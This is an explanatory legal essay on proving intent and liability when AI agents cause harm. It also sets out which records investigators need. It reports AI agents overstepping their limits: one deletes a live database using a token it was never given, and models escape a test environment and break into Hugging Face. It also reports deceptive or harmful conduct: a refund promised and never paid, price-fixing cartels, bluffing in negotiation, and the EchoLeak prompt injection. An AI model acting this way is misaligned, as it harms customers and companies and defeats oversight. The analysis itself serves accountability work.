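# Proving responsibility when an AI agent causes harm and no one wrote down an intention

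## Why enforcers look for internal messages, and what an AI agent leaves behind

In most legal systems, a serious crime consists of what a person did and their state of mind while doing it, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Whether a death is murder, manslaughter or a blameless accident may depend entirely on what the person responsible wanted or knew. The usual reason for this requirement, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, is that criminal punishment is severe, so societies mostly reserve it for people who acted deliberately. Not every law requires *mens rea*. Some minor offences don't, and Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that American consumer protection law covers what a company's AI agents do, while the criminal law on hacking may not.

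When a rule requires a state of mind, enforcers usually look for evidence of it in emails, chats and memos. With an AI agent, that evidence may not exist, because the agent can deceive a customer, fix a price or break into a computer without any person having written, or perhaps thought, that it should.

### Four states of mind

Much of American criminal law's vocabulary for state of mind comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) describes the provisions on state of mind as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. The Code divides culpable states of mind into four grades, all of which can be illustrated with the example of a used-car dealer.

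A person acts purposely when the result is his conscious object, as when a dealer winds back an odometer so that a buyer will overpay. He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. The dealer does this if he knows that someone else wound the odometer back and charges the price that the false figure supports. A person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The dealer is reckless if he notices that the odometer and the service book disagree and sells the car without checking. A person acts negligently when he is unaware of a risk he should have seen. The dealer is negligent if he misses the discrepancy because he never opened the service book, though any careful dealer would have. For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be gross.

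Under the Model Penal Code, purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what a person actually thought, while negligence depends on what they should have been aware of. Investigators can often prove negligence from industry practice and maintenance records, but to prove any of the other three they need evidence of what the person was thinking. Where a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires the prosecution to prove at least recklessness.

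### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Evidence of state of mind is nearly always indirect. The Ninth Circuit's *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in federal criminal trials, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as a witness's testimony about what she saw, heard or did. Circumstantial evidence is proof of one fact from which a jury can find another. For example, wet pavement in the morning suggests that it rained overnight, though a running garden hose could also explain it. The law gives neither kind of evidence more weight. In *United States v. Goldtooth*, an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit quoted a 1963 precedent stating that unlawful purpose generally cannot be proved directly, and that a jury may infer it from the circumstances of the act.

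No rule requires enforcers to find a written admission of intent. They value internal messages because these rule out other explanations for the conduct. An email in which a manager states his aim, written at the time and meant only for colleagues, is about as close to direct proof of intent as a court is likely to get.

### What the Volkswagen messages established

The Volkswagen diesel case shows how useful such material can be to enforcers. From 2006 the company's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, the engineers wrote software that recognised the standard government emissions tests. The car met the limits during those tests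 but switched to another mode on the road, where it emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount.

Outsiders first caught the discrepancy in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found two of three cars far over the limit, one by a factor of about 40. This was strong circumstantial evidence that something was wrong, but it left room for innocent explanations. Volkswagen employees offered several, blaming driving patterns and technical faults, and kept regulators occupied for more than 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

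The internal record left no such room. It contained the plan. In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues that a software function borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating, and that they could not use it in that form. It also showed that people knew the plan was wrong. When engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor heard them out, then told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two other supervisors instructed engineers to destroy a document explaining how the software worked. The record also showed who took part, through the recipients of emails and the attendees of meetings. The statement of facts traces six supervisors through nine years of decisions. Much of it concerns what people said in meetings, which probably came from witnesses, so the messages were not the only evidence, but they supported the witnesses' accounts.

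About 40 Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents as the company prepared to admit its emissions-cheating scheme. The company later recovered many of them, and prosecutors charged the destruction as a separate crime.

State of mind affected the size of the penalties as well as the verdict. Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, compared with $1.2 billion for Toyota in 2014 over cars that accelerated unintentionally. The Washington Times (2017) quoted Attorney General Loretta Lynch as saying that "a level of knowledge and intent" set Volkswagen apart from other carmakers. In 2025 a German court sentenced Jens Hadler, Volkswagen's former head of diesel-engine development, to four and a half years in prison for his part in the scandal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).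 Price fixing can leave similar written evidence. The Justice Department's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas* describes how currency traders at four banks manipulated exchange rates in a private chat room and called themselves "The Cartel".

### One run of an AI agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Most consist of a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model only produces text. The program, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company or person that puts it to work is the deployer, though one company can be both.

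A small episode from Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, shows the parts. In the simulation, a model, here Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists pricing, negotiation with suppliers and demands for refunds among the model's duties.

A run starts from the system prompt, the standing instructions written in advance by whoever sets up the agent. In Vending-Bench, those instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the model's bank balance at the end of the year. A user instruction usually follows for a particular job, such as booking a flight or answering a complaint. In the simulated business, no boss types requests, so the model responds to events instead. In this episode, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, a customer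 wanted a refund for an expired Snickers bar.

The model then writes a chain of thought, text it produces for itself before it acts or answers. Next, it makes a tool call, a recorded request to do something outside itself, such as send an email or make a payment. The scaffolding executes the request and adds the result, for example a confirmation or an error message, to the model's input for the next step. Claude offered the customer a $3.50 refund, but the customer never received it. In a later chain of thought, which Inc. quotes, Claude weighed the risk of bad reviews against the time needed to process the refund and decided against it "since every dollar matters".

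The stored record of such a run is a transcript of the instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and results. The transcript can also show an omission. In this case, it contains a promise to pay but no subsequent payment.

Like the Volkswagen papers, the text contains a plan and some awareness of the downside. A later model came even closer to writing an incriminating memo. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 wrote that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and later moved toward similar coordination anyway. If a sales manager had typed that into a chat, prosecutors would have had a good part of their case.

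But the Volkswagen email had an author whom a court could question and readers who learned something from it, whereas no person wrote Claude's chain of thought, and quite possibly no person read it before the harm occurred. Andon Labs also runs real vending machines with AI agents, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described checking all model output by hand as unsustainable once reasoning and tool calls are included. The company uses other language models to help. A damning passage on a company's server therefore does not by itself prove that anyone at the company knew. The passage also may not give the true cause of the conduct, since, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model's explicit reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind its actions. Legal theorists disagree about whether the law could treat a machine as having a state of mind at all.

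### The same input can give different conduct

Human witnesses change their stories. A language model can change its conduct, because its output comes from a draw. At each step the model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random in proportion to them. The standard formula is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

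where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens and T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Suppose only two continuations are in play, one leading to "pay the refund" and the other to "skip it", and paying scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1 the software picks paying about 88 times in 100. At 0.5 it does so about 98 times. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next, so in a run of thousands of steps one early draw can lead to quite different behaviour much later.

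An AI agent's behavior can vary enough between runs to matter in court. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes business simulations in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An investigator who saw only one of the other three runs would have found no cartel.

Test runs can support or undermine a deployer's claim not to have foreseen the harm. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 20. Ten independent test runs will miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so a deployer who says "it never did that when we tried it" may be telling the truth. A deployer who had watched cartels form in nine of twelve runs could hardly claim to be surprised. Even so, that deployer probably lacked knowledge as the *Model Penal Code* defines it. If a court treats the cartel as a result of switching the agent on, the deployer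 must have been aware that a cartel was practically certain, and a three-in-four chance falls short of that. Switching the agent on despite that risk looks more like recklessness.

### Three situations

An agent may cause harm because a person used it to carry out a plan. For example, a trader who wants to cheat customers can instruct an agent to promise refunds and never pay them. According to Just Security, AI assistance changes the user's criminal liability no more than a human accomplice's help would. The intent to cheat is the trader's, and he may well have typed it into the agent's instructions.

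A person may instead have known of the risk and gone ahead. Courts heard such cases long before AI, with differing results. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had been involved in some 30 incidents of threatening or uncontrolled behaviour. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and put savings first. Just Security takes these cases to suggest that a general awareness of danger will rarely be enough to convict a developer, but that ignoring specific warnings might be. An AI company's recorded test results could serve as such warnings.

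In other cases, no person foresaw the agent's conduct. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, without being asked, used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) finds no clear legal answer for the more serious incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke containment and hacked other companies. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

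Nobody foresaw the deletion, but perhaps somebody should have. Brinsa would look for responsibility among the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. A negligence claim could start from, for example, an access token for the live database stored in a file the agent could reach. The people involved in one event may also differ in what they knew and intended. A user can have a plan, a deployer can have seen and disregarded a warning, and a developer can have had no idea.

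If a real shop had run the agent, its owner might have wanted to cheat customers, might have seen the agent do the same thing in testing and launched it anyway, or might have learned of the problem only from the complaint. The transcript would show the same promise and the same missing $3.50 payment in all three cases, so an investigator would need other records to tell them apart.

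## Deciding whose state of mind must be proved

Peterson and Nolette, writing on the legal site Mondaq, imagine a struggling hospital that hands its billing to an AI agent, with instructions to maximise receipts and avoid violating the law. Some months later the agent begins assigning inaccurate codes to treatments, which inflates what the government pays for them. They use this example to show a possible gap in American criminal law. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who "knowingly and willfully" carries out a scheme to defraud, and no person at the hospital did that.

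An investigator trying to prove that crime may spend months looking for an email showing intent when no such email exists. The same overcharging could also support a civil negligence claim, for which the best evidence might be a test report or a staffing budget. The investigator therefore has to choose a legal theory first, because it determines whose conduct matters and what evidence would prove the claim.

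### What each theory requires

The most serious charges depend on what a particular person wanted or knew. To convict the hospital's billing manager of fraud, prosecutors would have to show that she asked for the false codes, or learned of them and let them continue. Her instructions to the agent are evidence of that, as are the reports and complaints she received. The agent's chain of thought matters much less unless she read it. Some offences also require proof of something besides a state of mind, such as an agreement between competitors in a price-fixing case.

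If the manager deliberately avoided learning a fact, courts can treat her as having known it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest that a company's failure to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support a finding of wilful blindness. That seems generous to prosecutors, because in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required that a person believe the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who skipped the tests to save money may not have held that belief.

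Recklessness and negligence shift the inquiry to the decision to deploy the agent. To prove recklessness, an investigator needs the warnings and test results, and proof that a particular person at the hospital saw them. To prove negligence, the investigator need only compare the hospital's precautions with those of a careful hospital. Gervais and Nay see recklessness as a promising way to reach crimes involving AI agents, but it does not obviously help with a statute that requires knowledge and wilfulness, such as the health care fraud law. They also raise the possibility of new endangerment offences, which would let prosecutors charge a company for deploying an inadequately controlled system without waiting for harm.

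A company can also be liable for what its agents do. In civil cases, under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, whatever the directors knew. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Peterson and Nolette cite a federal appeals ruling that a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", which means prosecutors must prove that at least one person had that intent. Gervais and Nay point to courts that have added together what several human employees knew. Under that approach, a court might treat the hospital as knowing about the false billing because one clerk saw the codes and another saw the treatment notes, though neither saw both.

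A product liability claim does not require proof of anyone's state of mind. The claimant must prove a defect, for instance by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the evidence concerns the developer's design choices. American courts long treated software as information or a service, so strict liability mostly did not apply to it. According to Gervais and Nay, courts increasingly analyse AI systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot.

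An organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent someone else's crime. Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must show that an associated person committed the fraud, but not that any director knew about it. An AI agent is not a person in law. The offence would therefore cover a clerk's use of the billing agent to inflate invoices, but probably not the case where prosecutors most need help, in which the agent inflates them unprompted.

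American food and drug law contains a harsher rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which officers are strictly liable for certain misdemeanours. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could extend it to the use of AI agents. The constitutional right to due process limits how far legislatures could go. Peterson and Nolette cite an Iowa ruling that accepted criminal liability for another person's act only where the penalty was slight, the conviction carried no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent.

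Until legislatures act, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, some of which double or treble the damages. The gap they describe in the criminal law may be narrower than the hospital example suggests, because in the example no human notices anything. At a real hospital, an accountant might see receipts jump, work out why and keep quiet, and would then have knowledge of what the agent did. But relying on employees' knowledge rewards companies for not reviewing an agent's work, since fewer reviewers means fewer people who can know what it did, and wilful blindness applies only to people who avoid the truth on purpose.

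### Programmed trading and the programmer's mind

Courts had to find a state of mind behind automated conduct well before AI agents existed. Two disputes over trading software show how they did it.

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, commissioned two programs that placed large orders and then cancelled them, to move prices in favour of his smaller, genuine orders. Traders call this spoofing. A jury convicted him on all counts in November 2015, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

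The statistical evidence showed that only 0.57 per cent of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those placed by other high-frequency traders. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as another trader filled part of one, or once the small orders had gone through. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* doubts that the decision would support a conviction on statistics alone.

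The other dispute arose in Singapore. B2C2, a company that traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine, used software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software needed a price to work from even when the exchange's order book was empty, so Boonen gave it a fallback of ten bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which lost its feed of outside prices, and the order book thinned out. The exchange's system then began closing the positions of traders who had borrowed ether, buying it back at the best price on offer, which was Boonen's fallback. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for some 309 ether.

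Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, but no human on either side had known about the trades as they happened. In a passage quoted by Daley (2019), the trial judge observed that the programs "have no mind of their own" and considered the programmer's state of mind instead.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority agreed that the programmer's state of mind is the one that counts. It considered the whole period from the writing of the program to the making of the contract, which also covers someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it. The majority asked whether Boonen, B2C2's programmer, knew or should have known when he set the fallback price that only a trader acting under a mistake would accept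 it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority let that finding stand.

The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to count, and that it hardly suggested he had planned to exploit such a failure. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, concluded from it that B2C2 knew there had been a fundamental mistake as soon as it saw the trades. He would have let Quoine undo them.

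### When nobody wrote the rule

In both cases a person had written the rule the software followed. Park could explain when the programs cancelled an order, and Boonen could explain why he chose ten bitcoin. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts deterministic programs, in which each step can be traced to a programmer's decision, with machine-learning systems, which may respond differently to the same input.

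Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, imagines a trader who trains a neural network to make money and gives it stock prices, business news and a Twitter account. The network learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to retweet news articles around its trades. Then a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, and the network makes a profit. Investors sue for market manipulation. The trader can truthfully answer that he asked only for profit and that the retweeting surprised him. If the law requires proof that he intended to distort the price, the investors lose. They will not find a witness like Park either, because the program contains no instruction to spoof. Bathaee expects tests of causation to fail for a similar reason, since many of them depend on what a person could foresee.

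Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, whose decisions nobody can reconstruct even afterwards, from weak ones, which an expert can probe to roughly rank the inputs that mattered. Neither description fits today's AI agents well. The machines Bathaee described decided "without being able to communicate" their reasons, but an agent writes a chain of thought, and an investigator can run the agent again. Claude Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act is the kind of text Bathaee thought would be missing.

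That answers only part of Bathaee's argument. The investors have to prove the trader's intent, and even a complete and accurate chain of thought would explain why the agent spoofed the market without showing that the trader wanted it to. On this point, Bathaee's argument still holds for an agent that acts unprompted.

Much of the reasoning in the two trading cases still applies to AI agents. Someone who asks an agent for a "decoy" has expressed the same intent as Coscia, probably in writing, so prosecutors may not need a programmer to testify. The Singapore rule about later knowledge also applies. If a deployer learns that its agent is spoofing and leaves it running to collect the profits, it makes no difference how the agent came to spoof. The inquiry into why a programmer chose a particular rule no longer applies, because the behaviour came from training and nobody chose it. In a 2018 patent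 case quoted in SCL's *Explainable machine learning*, the UK Supreme Court remarked that courts can identify the governing mind of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots", but somebody still has to work out how to do that for a trained system.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would keep the usual intent tests when AI merely assists a human decision. When it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent the system was, what constraints its creators or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it. He rejects strict liability because, he argues, people cannot take precautions against results they cannot foresee.

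### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI programs to agents who act for a human principal, create risks and have no intentions. They would apply two existing legal techniques. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, without looking for a real intention. Courts would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing an employee with software.

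In US defamation law, for example, a public figure must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, it makes no sense to ask what the chatbot knew or disregarded. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and updates, so the claimant would look for engineering records. A person who prompts the chatbot for the accusation and publishes it does have intentions, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply to them.

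They justify this by arguing that tests of actual intent exist to protect human freedom. People who fear that a court will misjudge them may stop saying true and useful things, but software has no such fear. However, the software's deployer pays the damages or serves the sentence, and a small newspaper that drafts stories with a chatbot may well drop an accurate one out of caution. Oddly, the proposal could also make a firm liable for carelessness if it used a trading agent, but only for deliberate manipulation if it used human traders.

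Ayres and Balkin reasonably reply that companies choose to use these systems and should bear the cost of the risks they impose on others. This argument is persuasive when the remedy is money, and their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are both civil. It is far less persuasive as a reason to imprison someone, where Peterson and Nolette's point about personal blame applies fully.

### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

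Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI systems cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always go back to a human. This is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions where the law needs them. But Gervais and Nay do start from a different premise, that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts use it to decide when a promise binds, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the written sale of his farm although he said he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Corporations can commit crimes even though they have no minds. A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the agent, without making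 the agent a legal person.

Courts often infer a human's purpose from persistence, because someone who works around an obstacle probably meant to reach the result. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave the same way.

In one experiment, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system in an environment set up to obstruct it with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the failures varied at random over 50 trials. The agent never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It finished more often under the most severe conditions than under mild ones, apparently because small fixes would not work and it had to start again with a different approach.

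The other experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence. One was told to minimise cost and obtain the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or a playbook. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

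Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they used controlled settings and that their results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with minimal human steering. They take this as more evidence of autonomy, but a court would more likely want someone to repeat the work. The server results are also weaker evidence of purpose than they seem, because an agent that keeps trying to build a server it was told to build may only be following instructions. The negotiations are stronger evidence because nobody asked the agents to lie.

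Still, an agent's purposeful behavior does not prove that any human had *mens rea*. Gervais and Nay accept this, and claim only that a machine's persistence affects what its deployer can plausibly deny having known. As evidence accumulates that negotiating agents bluff, a company that deploys one can less plausibly say the bluffing surprised it. This helps to prove negligence. For recklessness, the company's own test reports would be much better evidence than a law professor's experiment.

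Attribution also requires someone to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders who could be legally questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. This is little obstacle when a hospital runs its own billing agent, but it would be a serious one if someone started an agent anonymously and then abandoned it.

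### Starting from the transcript

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that trying to establish anyone's mental state is futile in tort, the law of civil wrongs. People give agents vague instructions, which makes their intent hard to prove, and nobody can yet interpret a neural network well enough for use in court. Yao proposes that courts instead use the log of the run to classify the harmful step by how the person and the AI were working together when it happened.

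One of Yao's examples began with a request by Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A court following Yao would ask four things:

- whether a human had set an overall goal
- whether logged subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step
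- whether the step fell within the agent's permissions
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as a large financial commitment, without asking for confirmation

Yao classes the sponsorship as joint planning because it was a means of getting to Davos, though an unauthorised one. The agent resembles an independent contractor, who chooses how to produce the result the client wants. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so responsibility moves towards whichever company let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation step.

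The roles in joint planning can also be reversed, with the AI advising and the human acting. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Yao compares the lawyers to professionals who rely on a consultant, and says they must check the advice but may share the blame with a developer that concealed how uncertain the advice was.

Yao's other two categories are autonomous drift and pure tool use. An example of drift is a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm, with no logged link to anything the user wanted. Yao likens this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. When an AI drifts, the user is no longer responsible, and the developer faces strict product liability. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, and the ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.

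The contractor comparison is the most contestable part of this scheme. Gervais and Nay reach the opposite conclusion from the same autonomy, because in agency law a principal who delegates more discretion usually takes on more risk. Under Yao's scheme, a company might even reduce its liability by keeping its instructions vague. As a safeguard, Yao says that a deployer can be liable for releasing an agent without limits, and that a user who knowingly grants blanket authority shares the fault. That would protect Heyneman better than it would protect the hospital. The scheme also relies on the subgoals the agent wrote down, which may not have produced its conduct.

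### California's AB 316

California's statute AB 316, as Yao describes it, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence to any of these claims. If a patient sued the hospital over a false bill, the hospital could not defend itself solely by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the system's design, which is the question Yao set out to answer. It removes a defence, but claimants must still prove their own case. Bathaee's trader could say that he never intended to manipulate the price, without arguing that the network acted alone, and the investors would still have to prove intent if their claim requires it. A company sued for negligence can still argue that it took reasonable care. The statute therefore helps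 claimants most under theories such as product defect, which do not require proof of anyone's state of mind.

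## Which records to secure, and who holds them

Suppose a government audit finds that the hospital's billing agent has been inflating its codes for eight months. The hospital has the agent's instructions and its own staff's emails, but an investigator who writes only to the hospital will miss many of the other records. The hospital probably rents the model, so the raw chain of thought, if it still exists, is on the developer's servers. The company whose software files the claims has a log of what the agent submitted, and the health programme that overpaid has the claims themselves.

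The table lists the main records, starting with those that tend to disappear first. The times are approximate because they depend on each company's contracts and settings.

| Record | How soon it can disappear | Who usually holds it | What it can help prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | At once if nobody stores it, otherwise often within weeks | Developer; also the deployer if it runs the model itself | What the model wrote before it acted |
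| Memory files (notes an agent keeps between runs) | At the agent's next edit | Deployer, or the developer if it hosts them | What the agent carried over from earlier runs |
| Tool and network logs | Days to months, as new entries replace old ones | Deployer, tool provider and victim | What the agent did, when, and with whose credentials |
| Transcripts | Weeks at some developers; as long as the deployer chooses | Deployer and developer | The order of instructions, tool calls and results |
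| System prompts and their edit history | At the next edit, unless software saves old versions | Deployer; developer for its own products | What people told the agent to do, and who changed it |
| Exact model version and settings | Months, as the developer updates or retires models | Developer; deployer's request logs | Which model to test, and under what conditions |
| Human messages about choosing, instructing and supervising the agent | Days to years, depending on deletion settings | Deployer and developer | What particular people wanted, knew or ignored |
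| Training and test records | Usually years | Developer; deployer and outside evaluators for their own tests | Whether anyone had seen the behaviour before |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Usually years | Developer; anyone, if the developer has published them | How the same model behaves when someone runs it again |

Somebody should copy the memory files before the agent runs again, because it may rewrite them. Transcripts should include the identifiers that developers attach to each conversation or request, since a developer may need them to find its own copy.

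The edit history of a system prompt can matter more than the current text. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company blamed a change to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Only the edit history would show who added that instruction and when.

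The exact version matters because a model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each seemed harmless. An investigator who had tested GPT-4o in March would have learned little about how it behaved at the end of April.

Records outside the company are valuable partly because the company may not yet know that anything has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the first misconduct before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In its forensic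 analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators can also compare a victim's logs with a transcript that may be incomplete or falsified.

### A framework for finding causes

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to work out why an incident happened. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, an approach borrowed from aviation and other safety-critical fields. System factors are present before the run begins, in the training, the system prompt or the scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular job and include vague tasks, tools with excessive access and web pages containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term does not assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

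In the hospital's case, training might have rewarded the model for raising revenue, the instruction to maximise receipts might have strengthened that tendency, and the agent might have misread a treatment note. Testing each explanation requires different records. Ezell and colleagues group these records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

They want activity logs for every component, not only for the model. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding didn't pass on all the error messages, and a log of the model's output alone would make this look like carelessness. For each tool, they want a record of its state before, during and after the run, any errors, and how the agent gained access. The record of access would be central in the PocketOS case, where a coding agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete a live database.

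One case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories show that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

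Ezell and colleagues propose that a company's incident report include the exact model version, settings such as temperature, and a redacted log. The company would keep the full logs and sensitive documents, and share them only when an investigator asks for them.

The framework is meant to prevent future incidents. Anyone trying to prove responsibility also needs records of what people said to one another about the agent, which none of its categories covers. Test results and change logs come closest, but a recklessness case needs the message showing that a particular manager read the test result and went ahead. Investigators have to add those messages to the list themselves.

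### The access METR asked for

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, dated 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that outside researchers establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also investigate whether there was deception or collusion by the agents, and whether the agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. The researchers would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

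METR wants these researchers to be able to run every model involved. They would also need to interview staff and to have either complete transcripts or the environments required to reconstruct the incident. They would search the training data with AI classifiers, partly to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. More thorough investigations could include ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

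For a negligence or recklessness claim, the search of the training data may be the most useful part. If a developer's training runs contain hundreds of similar episodes, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen another. Staff interviews could then show whether anyone had noticed the episodes.

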